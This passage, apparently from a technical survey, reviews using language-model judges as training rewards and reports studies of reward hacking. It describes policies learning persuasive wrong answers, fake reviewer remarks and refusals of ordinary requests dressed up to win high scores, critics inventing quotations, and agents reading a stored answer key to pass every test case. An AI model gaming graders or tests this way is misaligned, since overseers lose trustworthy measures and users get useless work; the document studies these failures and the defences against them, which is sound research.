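In the example, $t = 150/170$ and $u = 12/30$, which gives a score of 80.9 percent. But $u$ is based on only 30 answers. If the judge had passed 10 of them instead of 12, the estimate would be 83.2 percent. Shen and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by estimating all three quantities together and restricting the two error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled sample. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with similar methods. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative, though both versions still need human labels.

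Correcting the judge's average score does not fix its errors on individual answers. Adding 4 points to every answer's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The judge still rewards the 12 incorrect answers it passed and withholds reward from the 20 correct ones it failed.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, in an extreme case, a judge's errors reverse the ranking of the models it grades. Suppose the judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. Each improvement over the judge then counts as an error, so the best model gets the lowest score. If a developer used these scores as a reward, training would push a policy that is better than the judge back down to the judge's level.

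A finer correction would estimate the judge's error separately for different kinds of answer. Four yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer is long or cites a source, divide the answers into 16 groups. With 200 labels, each group has about 12, and the standard error of its correction is around 11 points. Zhu and colleagues show that the error of a method that estimates a separate value for each of $M$ patterns from $n$ labels grows slightly faster than $M/n$. The judge's bias can also differ between models, so Dorner and colleagues estimate it separately for each one. Every training update changes the policy, so a correction estimated for an earlier version can become inaccurate.

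Labelled samples are more useful for deciding when to stop training. If people label 200 new answers at each checkpoint, and the developer combines these labels with the judge's verdicts as in the example, the estimate of the policy's true score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 3.2 points. A fall of 7 points would probably be detectable, but detecting the first slight decline after the peak would take many more labels.

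## Reinforcement learning experiments with a judge as the reward

### Early successes

Off-the-shelf judges did well in the first experiments that used them as rewards, partly because the learner had few ways to exploit them. Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3 to reward an agent in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The agent responded to offers on behalf of a user who wanted it to reject unfair ones, for instance any share below 30 percent. The prompt gave either ten labelled examples or one example with a short explanation, without stating the user's rule, and GPT-3 judged whether the agent's decision fitted the user's wishes.

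With ten examples, GPT-3 was about as accurate as a small model trained on the same ten. With one explained example, only GPT-3 stayed accurate. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's accuracy by 32 percent on average and the agents' accuracy by 29 percent. Across this game, a set of two-player matrix games and a negotiation task, agents trained with GPT-3's rewards followed the user's objective 35 percent more accurately on average than the baselines did.

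The agents ended up about as accurate as GPT-3's verdicts. In the Ultimatum Game, almost no other result was possible, because the agent could only accept or reject, and Kwon and colleagues had collected GPT-3's verdicts on 50 proposals in advance. Training could reproduce the errors in those verdicts, but the agent could not cause new ones, whereas a language policy can because it writes the text that the judge reads.

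In direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues used a PaLM 2 model to score each answer during training. They reported better results than with an intermediate reward model. Comparing finished policies does not show how a judge's errors grow during training, so several later experiments use mathematics problems with an answer key hidden from the judge and the policy. Researchers can use the key to check at every stage whether the answers are improving or only the scores.

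### Small policies against frozen judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, is the most detailed test of off-the-shelf judges. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, ran all the computations and drafted the text under Wang's direction. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems. The judges were eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and had to answer Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the difference between the Yes and No logits, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

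Wang trained the policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), without a KL penalty. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and the algorithm makes a solution more probable if its reward is above the group's average. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33 percent of 200 held-out problems before training.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Policy's accuracy at step 150 | Share of answers accepted, start to step 150 | Fooled fraction |
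|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 2% | 62% to 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 9% | 68% to 100% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 11% | 60% to 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 21% | 59% to 94% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 25% | 57% to 91% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 30% | 60% to 88% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% | 47% to 58% | 0.37 |

The AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The fooled fraction measures how much more lenient the judge has become towards wrong solutions. If $u_0$ is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts at the start and $u$ the share that it accepts late in training, the fooled fraction is

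$$h = \frac{u-u_0}{1-u_0}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and at 1 the judge accepts every wrong solution.

With the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. So by the end, at least 66 of every 100 solutions were wrong but accepted. The accepted errors looked ordinary. In one solution that even the 7B Qwen judge accepted, the larger policy correctly worked out how many pictures each of three people had drawn but added the three numbers wrongly. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, average accuracy rose by no more than 4 percentage points at any checkpoint.

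To check whether the training recipe could improve the policies with a correct reward, Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95 percent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), too little to distinguish from no gain, so we can't attribute its failure to improve to the judges. They did cause its losses, because its accuracy stayed near 33 percent with the answer key but fell to 2 percent with OLMo-2 1B as the judge.

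In 11 of the 12 combinations, the solutions that the policy sampled during training became more accurate for a while, so someone who saw only the training logs would have thought the training was working. But when Wang tested the smaller policy after 50 steps with the 3B Qwen judge, its accuracy had risen by 13 points with random sampling and by only 0.4 points when it always wrote its most probable next token. The policy had mostly learned to give its most likely answer more often, which is the sharpening described in the previous section. Training on true answers had the same early effect.

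### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Policies fooled more skilful judges less. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's initial AUC and its fooled fraction was −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14), and within each model family the larger judge was fooled less. Size did not explain all the variation, since among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo-2. The Qwen judge did best even though the policies were also Qwen models, so its skill evidently outweighed any leniency towards models from its own family.

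Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead emphasise the gap in ability between judge and policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they write that reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting the judge's errors rather than doing the task better, "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If only the judge's skill matters, a judge that is good enough for one policy may serve for the next, but if the gap matters, every fixed judge becomes inadequate once policies have improved enough.

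Their experiment used much stronger models than Wang's. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in 2025, and the judge was the smaller, publicly available Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. The problems resembled those in a difficult American school competition. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. At the start, the judge solved 67 percent of the problems and the policy solved slightly fewer.

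This time the policy did learn from the judge's rewards. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose to a peak of 72.6 percent, then fell while the reward kept rising, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured for trained reward models. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones declined steadily. Late in training, almost all of the policy's solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a reviewer. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

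When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited the judge sooner. But these changes lower the judge's skill both in absolute terms and relative to the policy, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

Wang tried to separate them by pairing judges and policies crosswise. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy, in both size and measured skill, than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy. If the lead protects a judge, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, its fooled fraction passed 0.3 in a little over a third of the time the 7B judge's took, and settled 0.40 higher. A second pair of combinations gave the same ordering.

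This favours the judge's own skill, but not decisively. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not show statistically that skill predicts the outcome better than the judge's lead over the policy. Kenton and colleagues are concerned with policies that overtake their judge, but almost all of Wang's judges were at least as large as their policies. The one smaller judge solved about as many problems as its policy, so its result is hardly a test of that case. The gap between judge and policy could matter once the judge falls behind, even if skill matters most while the judge is ahead.

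### How often the policy is wrong

A policy can exploit a judge's tolerance for wrong answers only if it gives wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, turns this into a limit. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of its correct answers that the judge accepts and $u$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge's pass rate is $at + (1-a)u$, so it exceeds the true accuracy by

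$$(1-a)\,u - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The judge can overstate accuracy by at most 10 percentage points for a policy that is right 90 percent of the time, but by as much as 80 points for one that is right 20 percent of the time.

Zhou tested the limit with Qwen3 models on GSM8K. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them itself. Zhou then trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes accepted answers more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement learning loop. After two rounds, the model accepted 94 percent of its own answers, up from 72 percent, but its true accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the acceptance rate did not become inflated.

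Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by using an answer format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right 84 percent of the time, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points. The 74-point figure therefore applies to a handicapped policy, but problems that are hard for an unhandicapped policy leave just as much room for error. In a programming test without the handicap, a 1.7B model used its own verdicts to choose among its 16 attempts at each problem. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the judge's overstatement from 20 to 59 points, but the share of programs that passed their tests only from 27 to 29 percent.

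Whether the pass rate becomes inflated also depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs.

A panel of judges did not prevent the problem. Zhou had Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges assess the first model's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards, although the model had trained with only itself as judge. When the panel supplied the reward, the share rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel also rose, from 56 to 85 percent. Training to satisfy three judges at once seems to have led the policy to errors that judges in general overlook. In Wang's experiments, such errors transferred less between judges. Those that fooled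 the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly affected a Llama judge, and those that fooled the larger Qwen judges only partly affected it.

### Judges that reason before they score

Developers need judges most for requests that have no answer key. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treating gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as the truth. They used its scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models as judges. Some judges gave only a score from 0 to 9. Others reasoned first, most of them after training on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with the judges' scores as the reward, and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results.

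The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) and what happened in training.

| Trained judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught by gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low |
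| 4B, reasoning, taught by it | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning, taught by it | 89.3 | Became very high |

How often a judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b did not predict whether policies trained on it would keep improving. The 4B reasoning judge agreed slightly less often than the 14B score-only judge, yet its policies kept improving while the 14B judge's policies collapsed. Larger score-only judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four weights tested.

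The apparent success was also reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests and surrounded the refusal with text that made it seem correct. These answers were useless to the user, but gpt-oss-120b rated them highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

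The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6 percent, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent with a similar strategy. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are off-the-shelf judges and far more capable than an 8B Llama model. Being much more capable than the policy therefore doesn't protect a judge, which further weakens the gap explanation.

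The original Qwen3-4B, in its reasoning mode, was the only off-the-shelf judge that supplied rewards in this study. The scores it gave its policies rose rapidly, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement. A judge's ability to reason was therefore not enough to produce policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The judges that did produce such policies had also learned how gpt-oss-120b reasons, which may have led those policies to arguments that gpt-oss-120b rates highly.

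Two differences between the studies may explain why agreement scores failed to predict how well judges resist exploitation, while Wang found that more skilful judges resist it better. The judges in the table all scored between 86 and 90, too narrow a range for agreement to explain much, while Wang's had AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89. Wang also measured skill on the policies' own solutions, whereas Liu and colleagues used answers from a pool of other models.

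### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge may have many flaws that a given policy never discovers. To be reinforced, an exploit must occur among the policy's own samples, and the judge must accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply the two rates. For a pattern that the policy produces with probability $p$ and the judge wrongly accepts with probability $u$, a training step with $N$ answers yields on average

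$$N\,p\,u$$

undeserved rewards. They call this the pattern's exposure. With their $N$ of 256, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of answers and fools the judge 60 percent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that fools the judge 90 percent of the time but appears in only 0.5 percent of answers earns 1.2, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, although the judge handles the second one worse.

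Some judges accept answers with no mathematical content, such as stray symbols and empty stock phrases, even when they can see the reference answer, as they could in this experiment. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 patterns of this kind, then trained a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy began to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, a measure that combines the judge's error rate on a pattern with the policy's own tendency to produce it. The error rate alone identified that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's tendency alone did so in 2. The policy began to exploit a pattern with twice the exposure in about half the time.

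Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fell into any of the 14 pattern groups, so the researchers fine-tuned the model to produce the patterns. In three control runs without this fine-tuning, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. The formula ranks known patterns well, but a developer can apply it only to patterns someone has already thought to look for. The fluent wrong solutions in Wang's and Zhou's experiments have no fixed form, so they can't be counted this way.

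Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. GRPO's arithmetic helps to explain this. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of eight answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

When the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, that answer gets a weight of 2.5, whereas seven accepted answers would get 0.35 each. On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only accepted answer in its group and so dominate the update. Zhou's limit also suggests that exploits are a greater risk on hard problems, since a policy that often fails produces more wrong answers that could pass as correct.

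Wang was less successful at prediction. Wang screened eight candidate measures on the first eight combinations, chose the best one, and tested it unchanged on three new judges. Its errors in predicting the final fooled fraction were about twice as large as those of the plain AUC. Three judges are too few to settle which measure predicts better, but these results are no reason to prefer the more elaborate one.

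### What reduces the exploitation

A stronger judge delays exploitation and makes it less severe, but requires more compute. Liu and colleagues needed as many processors to run their reasoning judge as to train the policy. Judging in pairs took about six times as long. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the policy exploited pairwise verdicts sooner than scores for single solutions.

Rubrics, which list criteria for each request, improved a judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b more than they improved training. They raised the off-the-shelf Qwen3-14B's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but Liu and colleagues trained policies only with the fine-tuned version. Rubrics raised that judge's agreement by two points, and the policies still exploited it. This was a single experiment with rubrics written by a model, so it doesn't show how a policy would fare against criteria written by experts.

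Fine-tuning a judge can make it easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested a judge and a fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3 to 97.9 percent, but it also raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted one kind of empty answer from 13 to 63 percent. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. A different verifier, xVerify, almost never accepted such answers, and no policy exploited it. A developer who trains a judge should therefore test it on empty answers of this kind as well as on ordinary ones.

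Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before using the policy's. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong answers. Simply telling it to recompute the answer had done little, and it still accepted 72 percent. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If its solving accuracy is $s$, the share $u$ of wrong answers that it accepts is therefore at most $1-s$. This judge solved 93 percent of the problems, so the limit was 7 percent. Two rounds of training used the verdicts as the reward, in a version where the judge never saw the policy's answer while solving, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

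The method in effect has the judge write an answer key, so it only works for questions with one short answer that the judge can find. Accuracy did not rise in these runs, though rewarding correct answers added only 3 points under similar conditions. On programming problems, having the judge commit to its own solution first made an 8B judge more reliable but a 1.7B judge less reliable, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The limit also assumes that the judge and policy make different mistakes. Related models may make the same ones, since GPT-5 was lenient towards its own broken programs.

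To help the judge, Kenton and colleagues had one copy of the policy write a solution and a second copy critique it. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, and the judge read both the solution and the critique before voting. With the critiques, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same throughout training, and the policy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed 45 percent of the gap between that figure and the peak reached with the judge alone.

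In early trials without a word limit, critics won almost every case with long critiques, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error. Critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to quibble with them anyway, because only quibbling earned reward. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

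Early stopping helps only if training has first improved the policy. Stopping the plain run of Kenton and colleagues at its peak would have kept a gain of at least 6 points over the starting policy. For Wang's combinations of judge and policy, stopping at the best moment would have gained at most 4 points on average over repeated runs, although one run gained 8.5. Finding that moment requires human labels or an answer key, because the reward keeps rising after it. Even measuring the judge's growing leniency directly would be a poor guide to when to stop, because in 33 of Wang's 42 runs the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before the accuracy of the sampled solutions peaked.

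When a program can check the answers, that check is a better reward than any of these judges. Developers who need a judge for open-ended tasks can test it on checkable problems by training a policy against it, keeping the answer key hidden, and tracking whether the judge's pass rate diverges from the policy's actual accuracy. A judge that fails this test is unlikely to do better on essays, where errors are harder to spot, but passing it on mathematics guarantees little about other subjects.

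None of these experiments trained a policy as capable as the leading models of 2026. The most capable policy was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and most had 8 billion parameters or fewer. A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes on a given set of problems, so by Zhou's limit it has less to exploit. However, developers train strong policies on problems those policies still often fail, where the limit allows more exploitation. A stronger policy may also write more persuasive wrong answers than the 8B model that could already mislead GPT-4.1.

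## What is known from judges in use

For larger models, the evidence has to come from practice, mainly from public leaderboards and developers' own accounts of their training. It is weaker than evidence from experiments, where researchers can change the judge and keep everything else the same. A company that releases a new model has usually changed its data and instructions as well, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result is due to the judge.

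### How AlpacaEval rewarded length

AlpacaEval ranks chat models on a leaderboard, using a GPT-4 model as the judge. For each of 805 instructions, the tested model and a fixed baseline model both write an answer. The judge receives the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. By early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

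*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that AlpacaEval's original designers did not correct for length because people in their data also favoured longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to raise their scores, and longer answers were an easy way to do it. To measure the effect, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1 had a win rate of 9.2 percent when concise, 15.7 percent by default and 24.4 percent when detailed. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 15.8 percent by default, so the two models were about level until one sentence in the prompt put Claude 2.1 well ahead.

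GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own default answers rose from 22.9 percent when its answers were concise to 64.3 percent when they were detailed. More detail can make an answer better, so this test isolates length less cleanly than padding does, but it seems unlikely that quality changed that much.

### The regression and its results

Dubois and colleagues corrected the leaderboard by estimating what each win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, it predicts

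$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_m$ is the strength of the length effect. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for one model than for the other. The tanh function makes each additional unit of length difference count for less. A difference of one standard deviation enters the formula as 0.76, and a difference of three as 0.995.

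The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with $\Delta_x$ set to zero. Suppose a model has a general advantage of −0.4 and a length effect of 1, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the judge prefers the model with probability $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76)$, or 59 percent. Without the length term, the probability drops to $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40 percent.

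The table compares this correction with two simpler ones. The first column of figures gives the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes, which equals 1 when the two rankings are identical. The second gives the normalised standard deviation of the win rate across the concise, default and detailed prompts. The third gives how much a developer could gain by cutting bad answers short.

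| Score | Correlation with human ranking | Variation with verbosity | Gain from cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Win rate divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Average over longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is larger than it looks. With $n$ models and a difference of $d_i$ places between model $i$'s two ranks, the correlation is

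$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For the 38 models on both leaderboards, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by 3.8 places (root mean square), and 0.98 means they differ by 2.2. The evidence for the improvement is only suggestive, since a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07.

The regression also created a weakness, as the last column shows. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters except those that compare well with the baseline at a similar length. The regression would then attribute the short answers' losses to their length and correct for them. This trick raised one GPT-4 score from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ small unless the data strongly support a length effect, which limited the score to 12.2 percent.

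After the correction, GPT-4's June 2023 version, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. The biggest losses were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider these losses consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias. But preference training could also have made the models wordy for other reasons, and a leaderboard doesn't show why developers made their choices.

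The regression estimates $\phi_m$ from the judge's verdicts, so the value can be negative. Refitting it could therefore also correct a judge that penalises length, as the 2026 judges did. The method assumes that length deserves no credit, so it may mark down a model that writes more because it covers more. Dubois and colleagues suggest applying their correction to rewards in RLHF but tested it only on the leaderboard.

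### What developers disclose about their graders

Developers have described several graders that they used in training. Only Anthropic's was clearly off the shelf.

| Use | Grader | Trained to grade? | Combined with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitutional AI, 2022 | Pre-trained model with sample judgements in its prompt | No | Human labels for helpfulness |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, safety | Reasoning model with the safety rules in its prompt | Not stated | Other rewards, and labels from people and models |
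| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, open-ended requests | Kimi K2 itself | Yes | Rubrics and checkable tasks |
| Kimi K2, unsupported claims | Separate judge of single sentences | Yes | Rewards for other tasks |
| Kimi K2, selection of tool-use examples | Language model with a rubric | Not stated | Tests that run real code |

Anthropic's evidence is better than most because crowdworkers compared the finished models. They found the models trained with AI labels for harm significantly more harmless than those trained only with human labels. This result supports the training method as a whole more than the AI judge in particular, because the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The models trained with AI labels started reinforcement learning from a model already fine-tuned on its own revised, less harmful answers, while the others started from a pre-trained model. Anthropic had also told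 the crowdworkers to prefer harmless answers that engage with the question over evasive ones, and suspected that this lowered the scores of the models trained with human labels.

### A judge with the safety rules in its prompt

OpenAI used a judge to train its o-series models, which reason before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge as a reasoning model that is given the company's safety specification only in its prompt. The prompt contains detailed rules for the relevant category, such as self-harm, and summaries of the others. *Deliberative Alignment* also calls the judge a reward model, but doesn't say whether OpenAI had trained it to grade.

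The judge first selected sample answers for instruction tuning. It scored each answer several times, and OpenAI kept the lowest score because a single reading may miss a fault. If a judge misses a fault half the time and its readings are independent, four readings will all miss it only 6 percent of the time. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because a judge's repeated verdicts are strongly correlated.

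For many prompts, OpenAI also had a label for the right kind of response, such as a refusal. The label came from a person or a model and could be wrong. The judge's prompt attributed it to "another AI" and asked the judge whether it agreed. So even if nobody had trained the judge to grade, it did not always work from the specification alone.

During reinforcement learning for o1 and o3-mini, the judge gave an additional reward on safety-related prompts. Guan and colleagues no longer showed it the policy's reasoning, only the answer, because rewarding the reasoning directly might encourage the policy to write deceptive reasoning.

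An earlier model, o1-preview, did not receive this reward. Its refusals followed OpenAI's style rules 69 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for o1, and Guan and colleagues suspect that the judge helped. For replies to users at risk of self-harm, the rate was 1 percent for o1-preview and 92 percent for o1. But OpenAI had rewritten the guidelines for such replies between the two releases and scored o1-preview against rules it had never been trained on.

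Another experiment tested a variant of o1-mini, a smaller model, with safety data included in instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, both or neither. Using both worked much better than neither on disallowed content, style and attempts to bypass the rules, and using only one gave intermediate results. In this setup, safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning with this judge improves on using no safety data at that stage, but it does not compare the judge with human labels or a trained reward model.

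The graders used to test the finished models for disallowed content also had access to OpenAI's policies, so they could make the same errors as the training judge. Some elaborate attempts to bypass the rules confused an automated grader, but human reviewers confirmed the results of that test.

### A model that judges its own answers

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, serves as both policy and judge. For requests without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, it writes several answers and compares them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some target known forms of reward hacking, and others, written by people, cover particular kinds of instruction. K2 can weigh most of these criteria against its own priorities, so the rubrics do not fully determine its verdicts.

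Moonshot AI first used preference data to teach K2 to judge during instruction tuning. It then kept updating the judge during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable solutions. This should make the judge less likely to fall out of date as the policy changes, but it relies on skill in judging mathematics or code carrying over to judging essays.

Self-preference is less of a concern here than it may seem, because K2 writes all the answers to a prompt and overrating them all equally has no effect on training. Errors that K2 makes both when writing and when judging can still do harm.

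Moonshot AI used other checks alongside the judge. Programs verified that answers followed exact instructions, such as a required length, and another check looked for answers that falsely stated an instruction had been followed. Moonshot also set a maximum length for each type of task and penalized answers that exceeded it, which limited the reward for writing more even if the judge favored longer answers.

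On Arena-Hard's creative writing questions, K2 scored 85.0 percent, and the best of the six other models in the comparison scored 72.8 percent. K2 had trained on its own verdicts in this area, but its lead is weak evidence that this training helped, because Arena-Hard also uses a model as its judge, and a small policy had scored higher there by misleading that judge. Human votes are better evidence. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the successor to Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 votes. Voters couldn't compare it with a version of K2 trained without self-judgement, so we can't tell from the ranking what the judge contributed.

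### A case report on legal review and code quality

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a frank account of failures in systems that Wahi ran. In each system, one language model rewrote another's prompt, and the system kept the version that scored best. This process could exploit errors in the score just as reinforcement learning can, although it changed no weights. Nine of the ten test suites covered legal and commercial documents, and the tenth covered code quality.

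Some of the failures were errors of judgement. The judge rated one code library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, although the code contained passwords and silently discarded every error. In a contract review, an agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. In another case, the judge favoured explanations containing certain keywords, and the optimiser learned to put them into every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

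The two most dramatic failures had other causes, and a better judge would not have prevented them. In one, an optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning usable scores. The software then filled in a 3 for every score. Those 3s were closer to the reference scores than the real judgements were, so the system selected the broken prompt. In the other, agents working on a contract suite found the answer key among stored files and passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1 percent when they had no access to files.

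Wahi responded with fixed checks that a model's approval cannot override:

- Agents run without tools or access to stored answers.
- The models that propose changes cannot apply them, and they see only the training cases.
- Simple rules reject a change that is too large, breaks the output format or tells the agent to read files.
- Where a suite is large enough, some cases are held out to detect overfitting.
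- Each suite contains a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score signals cheating.

Over about fifty rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the model reviewer had approved a change that lowered the measured pass rate, in one suite from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The total overstates what the checks prevented, because it includes the placeholder prompt, which only a human audit caught, and two rejections caused by telling the optimiser a looser limit than the system enforced.

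On the two suites with free-form answers, a model judge determines the pass rate used to decide whether to keep a change. A change that raises the judge's scores without improving the answers could therefore pass both the main test and the held-out cases.

Wahi also revised the code-quality judge's instructions four times, but this did not raise its exact agreement with the reference scores. Asking the judge to explain before scoring raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, only five more of the 54 repositories. Even if the new order corrected five scores and made no correct ones wrong, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. The average error also fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points, so the change may well have helped, but a larger test is needed to confirm it.

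Wahi acknowledges another weakness in these agreement figures. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. (In the compliance suites, the labels came from human reviewers.) The judge agreed with the engineers on 80 percent of their 15 repositories, which were also used to tune it. That leaves about 41 percent agreement on the other 39. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, but the labels also came from a different source, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

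### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Companies have little reason to report that a judge ruined a training run. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that large technology companies often hide the most advanced research in this field. Selective publication can make a useless method look good. Suppose replacing human labels with a judge makes no difference on average, but results vary between projects with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the results are normally distributed and only teams that see a gain publish, the published gains will average 2.4 points.

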